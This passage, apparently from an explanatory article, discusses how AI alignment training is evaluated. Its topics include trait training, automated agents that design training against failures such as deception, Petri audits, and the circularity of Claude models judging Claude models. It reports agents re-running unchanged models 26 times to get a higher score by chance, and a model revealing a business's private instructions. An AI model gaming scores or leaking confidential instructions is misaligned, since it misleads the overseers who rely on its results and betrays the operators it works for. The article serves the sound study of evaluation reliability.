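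The improvement held up fairly well when the researchers tried to undo it. A prompt to give bad medical guidance cut the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but cut the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A test with harmful fine-tuning gave similar results, but its comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have provided some protection.

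Anthropic relies more on explaining its principles, while OpenAI's experiment rewards particular traits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* noted that nobody had yet compared the two approaches directly.

### From benchmarks to audits

Training a model against a fixed set of measurements can improve its behaviour more generally if the measurements are varied enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small open-weight models. Each agent worked on one failure, such as deception or compliance with disguised harmful requests, and tried to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks.

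The agents' target was the geometric mean of the improvements across benchmarks. If a method closes 36% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 4% on another, its ordinary average is 20% but its geometric mean is 12%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single benchmark. When the researchers had the agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

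For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran Petri audits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Other developers had made the tested models, so the judge wasn't assessing models from its own family, although a related Claude model had designed the training.

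As a side effect of the training, all ten selected methods lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers had ruled out methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their test was too small to detect moderate losses. The agents also tried many methods, and in 26 cases an agent re-ran an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain even when nobody cheats, which is a good reason to report a separate audit.

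In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the aim of raising its score on a Petri audit. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows that Sonnet 5 could raise the audit score with little data, but it is weaker evidence that behaviour improved, because the same audit was both the target and the measure.

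### When Claude grades Claude

Audits that use a related model as judge have a circularity problem, because a blind spot that Claude models share goes unnoticed in the audit as well as in training. Suppose that an old model breaks rules visibly in 15% of tests and invisibly in another 5%, and that training reduces only the visible violations, to 2%. The audit shows a fall of 87%, from 15% to 2%, but the true rate has fallen by 65%, from 20% to 7%. (The 5% is invented.)

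Failing such an audit is therefore more informative than passing it. *SpecEval*, a framework for testing whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, holds that, at a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification when the company's own model is the judge. A failure means that the behaviour, the judge or the specification needs attention, but a pass may only mean that the two models share the same misreading of the specification.

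The 205-rule audit provides some evidence on how much a judge's preference for its own family matters. The researchers also tested models against OpenAI's specification, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor and judge. The violation rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o, 5.1% for GPT-5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.2, though one passage gives lower rates for the last two. Another company's models therefore showed a similar improvement with a Claude judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher violation rate (5.6%) than GPT-5.2, the opposite of what strong favouritism would produce.

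The comparison is imperfect because the two companies want different things. Three of Sonnet 4.6's eleven violations reflected these differences, including one in which it revealed a business's private instructions to a user who asked about them. GPT-5.2 had a violation rate of 15.0% on Anthropic's constitution, which may partly reflect its training on a different set of rules. A judge with no bias towards models from its own family could still share errors common to models from different companies.

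Missed harms are hard to find in this audit because the Haiku models reviewed only the transcripts that the first judge had flagged. They could remove false alarms but couldn't recover violations the judge had overlooked. Only the lead researcher's spot checks could do that. It would be better for people, or a judge from another company, to grade a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of these contain a violation, they would have to read about 150 and find none. That is most of the transcripts for one model, but it is feasible, though specialists would have to read those on medicine or law.

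*Constitutional Adherence*, part of a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit by the model's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic briefs an investigator model on 40 areas of the constitution, and the investigator invents situations where following the constitution differs from what any well-behaved model would do. Each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3 on each of 15 dimensions, where 0 means competent but unremarkable behaviour. This design helps separate the influence of the constitution from general improvement, which was difficult in the 205-rule audit, but it doesn't by itself make the grader independent.

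A model's approval of its constitution does not provide an outside check either. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview whether it endorsed the document, it said yes in the first sentence of all 25 responses. Each time, it also pointed out that it is difficult to evaluate a document that shaped its own training. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the constitution in 48% of responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%.
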